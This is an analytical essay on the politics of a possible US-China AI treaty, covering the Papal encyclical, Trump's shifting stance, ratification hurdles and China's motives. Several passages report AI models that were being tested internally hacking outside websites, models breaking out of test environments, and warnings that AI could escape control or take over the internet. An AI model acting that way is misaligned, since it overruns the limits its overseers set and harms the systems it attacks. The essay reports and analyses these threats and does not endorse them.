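Religious leaders appeal to a head of state's conscience rather than his fear. When the American Catholic bishops were drafting a letter on nuclear weapons, the Reagan administration took it seriously enough to lobby them. The bishops published the letter in 1983, and Reagan still deployed missiles in Europe later that year.

Pope Leo XIV made a similar attempt with AI. He signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). At the presentation he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" (*'AI needs to be disarmed'*). According to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he used such a forceful phrase because the moment called for words capable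 of "awakening consciences". In the encyclical, he also asks for a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race (PPC Land, *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*).

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, called what he had read of the encyclical "profound" and said the world needed the Church's moral leadership on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. A week earlier he had predicted it would have "some influence". But at the same briefing he said Trump wanted to win the AI race against every other country, according to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026).

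*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the Pope, makes the bolder claim that the encyclical is already having an effect. It cites two events that followed within days: Vance quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets, and Trump signed an AI order he had earlier shelved. The link to Trump's order rests on timing alone. White House staff had been negotiating an order for months before the Pope published anything, so he can't have prompted the drafting, although he might have made the order easier to sign.

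His influence in Congress seems to concern other subjects. In *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026), Catholic policy experts say the encyclical was shaping discussions and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and worker protection. By August its supporters included Bill Gates, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026). There is no public evidence that the encyclical changed Trump's position on China, and less than four months after it came out, Trump was calling the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

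### Warnings from April to September 2026

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. Mythos had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

The first two steps of the sequence then happened almost as campaigners would hope, but to the vice president, JD Vance. A White House briefing heightened his concern, and on a call with the heads of the leading AI companies he was "alarmed" that such models could enable attacks that local governments could not handle. *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026) relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which also reported that the White House was considering an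 order to establish formal oversight of the most advanced models. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the banking system.

In May, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, persuaded him to scrap a planned order that would have put models through an extended government review. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were caught off guard, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Trump did sign an order on AI security on 2 June, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses followed. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare interprets the order and memorandum as a more cautious stance, though both are also meant to speed up the national security agencies' adoption of advanced AI. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai conclude that Washington was trying to see and control more of what the companies were building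 while continuing to accelerate AI development.

Tech Times calls Mythos the immediate catalyst for putting AI safety on the agenda in Beijing that month. That is plausible, but Bessent gave a different reason for talking to China: "because we are in the lead".

In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked outside websites. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the attack on Hugging Face the "most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If vivid evidence were enough to change a leader's mind, these incidents should have moved Trump more than anything else that year. By mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times'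 *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

Trump responded to warnings about AI by attacking the people who gave them. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Two days later, Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reported that he also asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Someone who distrusts the person giving a frightening warning can treat it as a trick. Stock prices had also slipped on the morning of Trump's remarks on the prospect of slower construction.

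The incidents did eventually shape some terms within the United States. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what went wrong in July. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published comparable terms between the two countries.

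### What changed in November?

The outages began on 12 November, when a network fault disrupted Microsoft's email and other services around the world. The next day, a router in Arkansas overloaded the air traffic network and halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Over the following days, several large banks, Apple and a classified National Security Agency network also had problems, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump fires cyber chief Sean Cairncross after outages hit airports, banks, NSA*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and uncoordinated, and that maintenance and technical changes had caused them.

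AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. According to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026), cybersecurity experts thought companies had probably been rushing to patch newly discovered flaws, which AI tools make easier to find. On 19 November the administration replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Khaleej Times' *White House fires cybersecurity chief after widespread outages* (2026) linked his departure to the outages and to growing concern about AI threats. But his removal is weak evidence of what Trump feared, because officials also gave reporters other reasons for it. Hanson's *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (2026) reported their statements that Cairncross lacked the right credentials and that the White House wanted a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate.

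Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi the next day. Their meeting is a likelier reason for the new wording than fear caused by the outages. The worst failures were over when he told the APEC summit on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. He met Xi a few hours later.

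Another explanation is that Trump endorsed work his officials had already done. As early as September, Roytburg reported that they were discussing guardrails with China while Trump publicly rejected them. In October, a new White House task force set out to reconcile the factions in his Cabinet, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent planned to talk to He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing models and an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). "Joint guardrails" would be a natural name for that list. This explanation fits the dates best and doesn't require Trump to have changed his mind. Fear may still have played a part through Bessent, who had been worried about the banks since the spring.

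A third explanation is the resignation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had influence with Trump and described the risks of AI as overblown. He resigned in mid-November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US authorities are investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. The scandal strengthened officials and members of Congress who want a firmer line on China, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. That helps explain the tighter chip rules of 16 November, but stronger China hawks would be an unlikely reason for a joint project with Xi. Huang was back in his job within 11 days, with Trump's support, as Random Lengths News' *Whoever Wins AI* (2026) recounts.

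Domestic politics also motivates leaders. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterm elections and that Xi gave him a stage.

Alternatively, Trump may not have changed much. In May, *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported a shift in the rhetoric of Trump and his circle, months before Trump called the danger a hoax. He has gone back and forth all year, and sceptics doubt that Shenzhen produced anything solid. *In Shenzhen, Trump treats deference to adversaries as peace* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes his practice as "summitry without substance".

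The election, the outages, Huang's resignation and the meeting with Xi all fell within 17 days, so their order can't show which of them mattered. Historians can test claims about Reagan against his diary, but nobody outside the White House has a comparable record for Trump.

### Fear of the other side's AI

Fear can also speed up an arms race. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Harry Truman's advisers debated whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said they could, he ordered the work to continue in January 1950. The Cuban crisis had a similar effect on the Soviet Union, which kept enlarging its nuclear forces while the hotline and the test ban came into effect. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able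 to do this to the Soviets again.

The commentator Bill O'Reilly thinks Trump feels this kind of fear. In an interview reported on 1 December, he said Trump was "not scared" of AI but believed China would use it to dominate the world (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). This is only O'Reilly's interpretation, though it fits much of what Trump has said in public.

The two fears have opposite effects in the stag hunt above, where restraint made sense only if the rival was at least 2/3 likely to hold back too. If a leader comes to fear a catastrophe that could strike both countries, and so takes 1 point off every outcome in which anyone races, the threshold falls to 1/2. If he instead fears domination by his rival, and so lowers the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to −2, the threshold rises to 4/5. If he has both fears, it returns to 2/3. Other payoffs would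 give different results, but a campaigner who frightens a president about AI in general could easily leave him no readier to sign.

Bessent's public position combines both fears. He has worried about attacks on American banks, yet on 8 September he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, thinks this may leave room for an agreement, since his objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause. It also acknowledges that Washington might refuse even then.

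## What does a leader stand to gain or lose at home?

Washington might refuse a pause even if Beijing offered one, because an American president has to bargain at home as well as abroad. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates both with a foreign government and with the legislators, officials, companies and voters who can block or wreck the result. Putnam called the agreements that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two leaders can make a deal only where their countries' win-sets overlap.

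Suppose limits on American AI could run from 0, no limit at all, to 10, a complete halt. If China insists on at least 3 and the Senate will approve nothing above 5, the presidents can agree on anything from 3 to 5. If the Senate's ceiling falls to 2, no treaty can satisfy both China and the Senate, however well the presidents get on.

A tight constraint at home can also help a negotiator. A president who can prove that the Senate will accept only a small concession may get a deal on those terms, when he would otherwise have agreed to a larger one. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling. But the other government may doubt that he can get any deal approved. Putnam distinguished between leaders who break their word and leaders who want to keep it but can't get the deal approved, though the other government may not care much about the difference.

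### Why hawks find it easier

Richard Nixon had built his career on anticommunism before he flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. Some conservatives were furious, and Republican congressman John Ashbrook ran against him in the primaries, but Nixon won 49 states that November. The usual explanation is that nobody could plausibly call him soft on communism.

But Nixon also asked very little of Congress. The communiqué that ended his visit was not a treaty, and much of it set out the two governments' disagreements. Jimmy Carter, who had a more dovish reputation, established full diplomatic relations in 1979, and Congress responded with a law providing for continued arms sales to Taiwan.

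Kenneth Schultz turned the idea of a hawk's advantage into a formal model in 2005. In the model, voters can't tell whether a rival will return a friendly gesture. They know that a dove might make the gesture even when the odds are poor, so if it fails, they have reason to replace him with someone tougher. A hawk who makes the same gesture shows that even he thinks it is worth the risk. Lasting cooperation is most likely when a moderate hawk begins it.

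Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They described an imaginary American president, known as either a hawk or a dove, and asked people to judge his policy toward a rival. Hawks who made peace overtures got a better reception than doves who did, whether the overture succeeded or failed. Respondents had more confidence in an overture from a hawk and tended to see him as a moderate for making it.

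A tough reputation seems to hurt a leader abroad, however. In 2021 political scientists ran two similar experiments in which Americans read that a Russian president was closing military bases in the Arctic, and then said whether the United States should close some of its own. In the first, with 2,186 people, the United States was the stronger power in the region. When a Russian hawk closed one base, about 30% wanted to respond in kind. When a dove did so, support was 16 points higher. Closing five of Russia's seven bases did not significantly narrow the gap. In the second, with 2,389 people, Russia was stronger, and few respondents wanted to match the closure of one base, whether a hawk or a dove ordered it.

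Chinese officials would not necessarily react as American survey respondents do. The reputation that protects a president at home may make his offer look like a trick to officials in Beijing.

### What doves pay

Doves have signed arms treaties too. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines what they must give up to get a treaty ratified. In its model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether a treaty is safe, but most senators do not. A very dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so senators learn nothing about the rival from his signature. They look for guidance to a specialist, who can demand concessions from the president in return for an endorsement.

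The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it, because a specialist would demand more for backing a dangerous treaty than a safe one. These concessions are the "ratification premium" of the title, and they have usually been extra defense spending that the treaty doesn't restrict.

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all nine, each with at most six votes against. Democratic presidents signed six, of which the Senate approved four and rejected one, and Carter withdrew the other. With so few cases, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, but the approvals Democrats won were often harder to get.

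Nixon had to concede less to win support at home for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) than Carter did for the second (SALT II). In 1972 Nixon satisfied the Pentagon by investing in a new submarine and a new bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter, who had canceled that same bomber, needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democratic senator. Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter held out for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and no concession would have been enough. The political scientist Dan Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August 1979.

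### Is Trump a hawk on AI?

In this model, a dove on AI is a president who would accept limits on American development even if China ignored its own. Nothing in Trump's record suggests that he would. He has refused to slow AI development and says that whoever wins AI wins, so senators who saw him sign real limits could infer that he thought them safe, or that he wanted a ceremony. The model is built on the assumption that a president cares about security. A president who is thought to want a prize has a credibility problem that a reputation like Nixon's for anticommunism would not solve.

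Trump's reputation on China has softened. NCAFP (2026), a foreign policy institute in New York, noted that he was treating China as a peer, holding back new export controls and delaying shows of support for Taiwan. As of May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, but no chips had been delivered, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

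Hawks, including Democrats, therefore criticize Trump. Third Way, a center-left think tank, warned in *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing* that he could trade away America's long-term strengths for a short-term deal. The America First Policy Institute, which had published Salvador's praise for Trump's AI diplomacy, also published *Trump–Xi Summit* (Tozzi, Savit and Hood, 2026), whose subtitle warns that handshakes will not erase the China challenge.

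Trump would probably have a hawk's advantage in selling limits on American AI, because he plainly dislikes them. That advantage would be much smaller if the US offered looser chip controls as its side of the bargain, because critics already suspect he would grant those anyway.

Hawks also have a reason to wait. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a hawk who turns down a mutually beneficial deal before an election because he expects to get better terms afterward by threatening to walk away. Trump can't run again, so this incentive applies less to him than to a Republican who hopes to succeed him.

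### Two polls, one number

Campaigners tell Trump that an agreement would be popular, and two of them cite 77% support, though for different poll questions. Guerreschi writes that 77% of American voters support a "strong international AI treaty", while Salvador writes that 77% of those polled support a Trump deal with China on AI.

Guerreschi names no pollster, but the figure matches a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. After being briefed and shown arguments on both sides, 77% of respondents favored an international agency, modeled on the IAEA, that would develop standards for large-scale AI and could "monitor and inspect whether their standards are being met". Such an agency would be a strong form of regulation, but not the ban on superintelligence that Guerreschi wants.

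A newer survey comes closer to his wording. In February 2026 the Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults whether the United States should work with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 77% were again in favor, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. This survey can't be Guerreschi's source, because he was already using the 77% figure. In May and June the program asked people about the proposal in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where support ranged from 70 to 84%. But "regulate" could mean almost anything from a reporting rule to a halt.

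Salvador cites a poll in which 77% of respondents supported, and 9% opposed, an agreement between Trump and Beijing aimed at "making sure terrorists can't use AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons". He does not say who conducted the poll or give the full question. The high support is unsurprising because the wording he quotes includes a benefit and no drawback. It also describes a narrow deal, and the result doesn't show whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors or slower progress at home.

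### What happens when the question gets harder

Americans seem to prefer conditions to an outright ban. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and they chose standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, a temporary ban won by 63% to 17%. In the same poll, 82% wanted companies to hold off on AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, which would amount to a ban for as long as nobody could do that.

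An earlier poll, reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, separated the two positions more clearly. It found that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

Mentioning China makes Americans warier of limiting AI. America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements "to limit the development of AI technology". Support for developing American AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI.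 This is weak experimental evidence, since the same people answered before and after and may have guessed what the pollsters were after. A better test would name China as the partner to a randomly chosen half of respondents, and tell some of that half that the agreement would include inspections.

People can also find an objection convincing and still support a treaty. When CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, surveyed Americans about a ban on autonomous weapons, between 60 and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that the United States would give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Even so, 74% favored the ban.

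RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China. Montanaro's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports that they also want to keep trading with China, though they see it as an economic rival that seeks global dominance. A president would have to reconcile these two wishes, and a deal that preserved the American lead would fit both better than one that let China catch up.

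### Would a popular deal help Trump?

Guerreschi put Trump's approval at 35 to 40% and thinks such low ratings make Trump more open to a bold treaty. A commenter on *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty*, the LessWrong version of his appeal, compared this to expecting a gambler deep in debt to start making good bets. The commenter expected Trump to keep making the kind of decisions that had led to the low ratings.

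An unpopular president has a motive to find something popular, but he has easier choices than an AI treaty. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) observed in May that Chinese purchases of soybeans and aircraft would look good for a "politically vulnerable administration", even if they did not make up for the damage of the trade war. Most Americans would favor lower tariffs in return for larger Chinese farm purchases, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). Trump can also announce a soybean sale quickly and without Senate approval.

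Voters may also barely notice a treaty. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found majority support for it, but 83% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Such approval puts little pressure on a president to act, though it protects one who has already decided to.

### Finding 67 votes

If every senator votes, 34 opponents can block a treaty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the new Congress convenes in January. In a Senate with 51 Democrats and 49 Republicans, for example, a treaty that every Republican supported would need 18 Democratic votes.

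An opposition majority has not always been a problem. Democrats held the Senate 55 to 45 in 1972, when it approved Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 88 to 2. But the parties have grown further apart since then, and only 32% of the Republican senators who voted on Obama's New START treaty supported it. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator. The premium therefore rises with partisanship, even if nobody's opinion of China changes.

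Senators' views on talking to China about AI do not follow party lines. Semafor interviewed three of them after the Beijing summit. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration's approach because he wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey and a former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property. All three were discussing talks, so Lankford's support does not show that he would vote for a treaty.

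Trump might have to make unusual concessions to win Senate votes. Carter and Obama offered defense increases, and Moscow does not seem to have objected. Democrats could instead ask Trump for binding AI rules at home, which he has resisted. China hawks could ask for tighter export controls, which would complicate talks with Beijing. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Trump might therefore lose Xi's support by agreeing to what the last few senators wanted.

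The AI industry would be divided over a treaty. Amodei has asked governments for a narrow agreement, while other industry figures have spent heavily against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules they considered too strict. Companies would lose little from a ban on helping terrorists, but a cap on their most advanced models could make some of their business plans unworkable, and those companies would presumably lobby against it.

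Trump's own officials may be a more immediate obstacle. Before Shenzhen, Bessent complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that China could see the infighting and did not really know whom to talk to. In Putnam's terms, the Chinese can't tell which deals fall within the American win-set, because the Americans haven't agreed on that among themselves.

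Losing a ratification vote would be worse for Trump than never holding one. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier. Bower (2008) recalls that the vote was regarded as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. A president who doubted he had the votes would have good reason not to submit a treaty to the Senate.

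Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. The Senate approved New START about eight months after Obama signed it, so it could still approve a treaty signed in 2027 before Trump leaves office, but negotiators would first have to write one. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expected relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress convened.

### Does an executive agreement avoid the problem?

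An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds vote, which is why Kreps and colleagues expect polarization to push presidents toward such agreements. But it does not always avoid Congress. Nixon submitted SALT I's limits on offensive missiles as an executive agreement, and both chambers voted on it. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States commits to limiting its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI model is an armament, but a limit on military AI might well fall under that law.

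A president can direct his own officials much more easily than he can direct private companies. Trump could order agencies to run an incident channel, compare testing methods with the Chinese and keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. To make American companies stop training more capable models, he would probably need a new law, or an emergency power that the companies would challenge in court. An executive agreement could cover most of a narrow deal, but he would have to go back to Congress for a broad one, and Democrats will control both chambers.

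Congress could also undermine an executive agreement after Trump made it, for example by passing the MATCH Act. He could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him, which gives a president considerable protection while in office.

A US president cannot guarantee that an executive agreement will outlast his term. In March 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018, and he also abandoned the Paris agreement. If Xi expects Trump's successor to abandon an AI agreement, he has little reason to make permanent concessions in return for promises that may last two years. He would do better to trade for things the United States can deliver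 before January 2029.

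## What would move Xi Jinping and the Chinese leadership?

Many campaigners assume that Xi is already willing and only Washington needs persuading, because China has called for international rules on AI since 2023. Kulacki (2025) comes close to this view in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. After a meeting with Chinese experts in Tokyo, he wrote that China's leaders were open to sharing what they had learned about governing AI, while many people in the American industry and government considered cooperation with China unacceptable.

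The claim is fairly well supported for talks and institutions but much weaker for a broad deal, because none of China's main proposals would limit how capable its own models may become.

### What China has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China argued that AI should stay under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. China also supported discussing a new international body within the UN, and opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold other countries back. That last objection was plainly aimed at American export controls, which the Biden administration had tightened the day before.

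China followed this in July 2025 with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, days after Trump published an American plan subtitled "Winning the Race". Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, compared the two in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The Chinese plan was less specific. It called for help to developing countries, a governance system built through the UN and an international framework for AI safety, but also for joint "innovation breakthroughs". Hine thought China had left the United States to choose between engaging and looking obstructive. If she is right, Beijing gained from the plan even if Washington ignored it, much as Stalin gained from his disarmament campaign in 1946.

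The proposal that has gone furthest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China first suggested in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the signing, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Such an attempt would fit poorly with China's support for the UN as the main channel, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

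The founding members include ten African countries, Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, but not India, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Public accounts of the agreement mention a headquarters and broad aims, but no limits on frontier models. Little has become public about the organization's work since July.

### Did China refuse to slow down?

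On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remark as a response to Amodei's call, and foreign media reported that China had rejected a slowdown.

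The Chinese record is less clear. *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reproduces the exchange. Reuters had asked about the call to slow down together with Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's phrase, 散播各种威胁叙事, literally means "spreading various threat narratives". He may therefore have been objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat at least as much as to warnings about AI.

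The next day, Bloomberg asked Guo to explain. He replied that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it, repeating word for word a sentence from a speech Xi gave in July. That sentence assumes that AI will keep advancing quickly and that safeguards should keep up. Guo did not say whether China would slow down. He added that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, according to the official English quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

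China's government has shown no interest in slowing down, but it has not publicly rejected a mutual slowdown with the United States, because Washington has never offered one. Bessent's statement that "the Chinese won't pause" is therefore untested.

Chinese advisers have been blunter. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). Gao wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the Chinese experts also favored safety measures and global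 cooperation. Their position would allow a narrow deal but rule out most broad ones.

### Recognition as an equal

Xi has long wanted American presidents to treat China as an equal. In 2013 he urged Barack Obama to accept a "new model of major-country relations", a phrase that American officials used for a while and then dropped because it seemed to concede too much. The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" announced in Beijing in May gives Xi something closer to what he asked for then.

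AI suits this kind of recognition unusually well because everyone ranks the United States and China as the top two countries. In May Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interpreted his remarks as the first public American acknowledgment that China was an equal competitor. That reading was generous, since Bessent also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

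The best evidence that status affects Chinese policy on AI is an answer Guo gave in September. A reporter asked him whether the new dialogue and incident channel were closer to American thinking than to the broad, multilateral approach China had always preferred. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel, but he called the dialogue with Washington an integral part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路* in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. China had accepted a format nearer to the American one, and its spokesman justified this partly by what it meant for the relationship. However, China may have accepted the format simply because it was the only one on offer.

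Recognition has the same weakness as an incentive for Xi to sign a demanding treaty as praise has for Trump, because Xi can get most of the status without limiting anything. Trump called the two countries "the G2" before meeting Xi in October 2025, and has met him three times this year. Jointly sponsoring a treaty that other countries then join would add to Xi's status, as the Paris agreement did, but it may not add much.

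### Leadership among developing countries

Xi gave his fullest recent statement on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in a speech Xinhua published in English as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*. He said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo, and that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, centers for applying AI in six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries.

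These promises require money and diplomatic effort, so they are better evidence of a motive than the rhetoric. They also bring China diplomatic benefits. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president praises China's leadership, and Guterres says that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

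Guterres's remark shows why this incentive can conflict with the previous one. A text that two presidents negotiate privately and then present to everyone else is governance by a very small handful. In the 1960s, China attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a scheme by two superpowers to protect their monopoly, and it did not join until 1992. Its leaders have also avoided the "G2" label, and Premier Wen Jiabao told Obama in 2009 that China did not agree with the idea.

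Xi would probably accept the same sequence as in 2014, when he and Obama jointly announced national climate targets and committed themselves to a UN agreement the following year. But he would want an AI treaty to give developing countries something, and he has promised them access to the technology. Many of WAICO's members would see a treaty that only restricted AI as the "new historical injustice" that Xi warned against in Shanghai. China might ask for the text to go through the UN or WAICO, which Trump would dislike.

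### Keeping the technology under control

The Communist Party has a strong interest in not losing control of anything important, and Chinese regulators have for some time taken seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, based on Reuters reporting, traces this concern through successive official frameworks. The 2024 framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 framework added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

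The latest version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026. In its Chinese preface, the technical committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement. The committee urges attention and vigilance about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. A page later, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

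Such guidance isn't law, but firmer measures are coming. In May three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Regulators are also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

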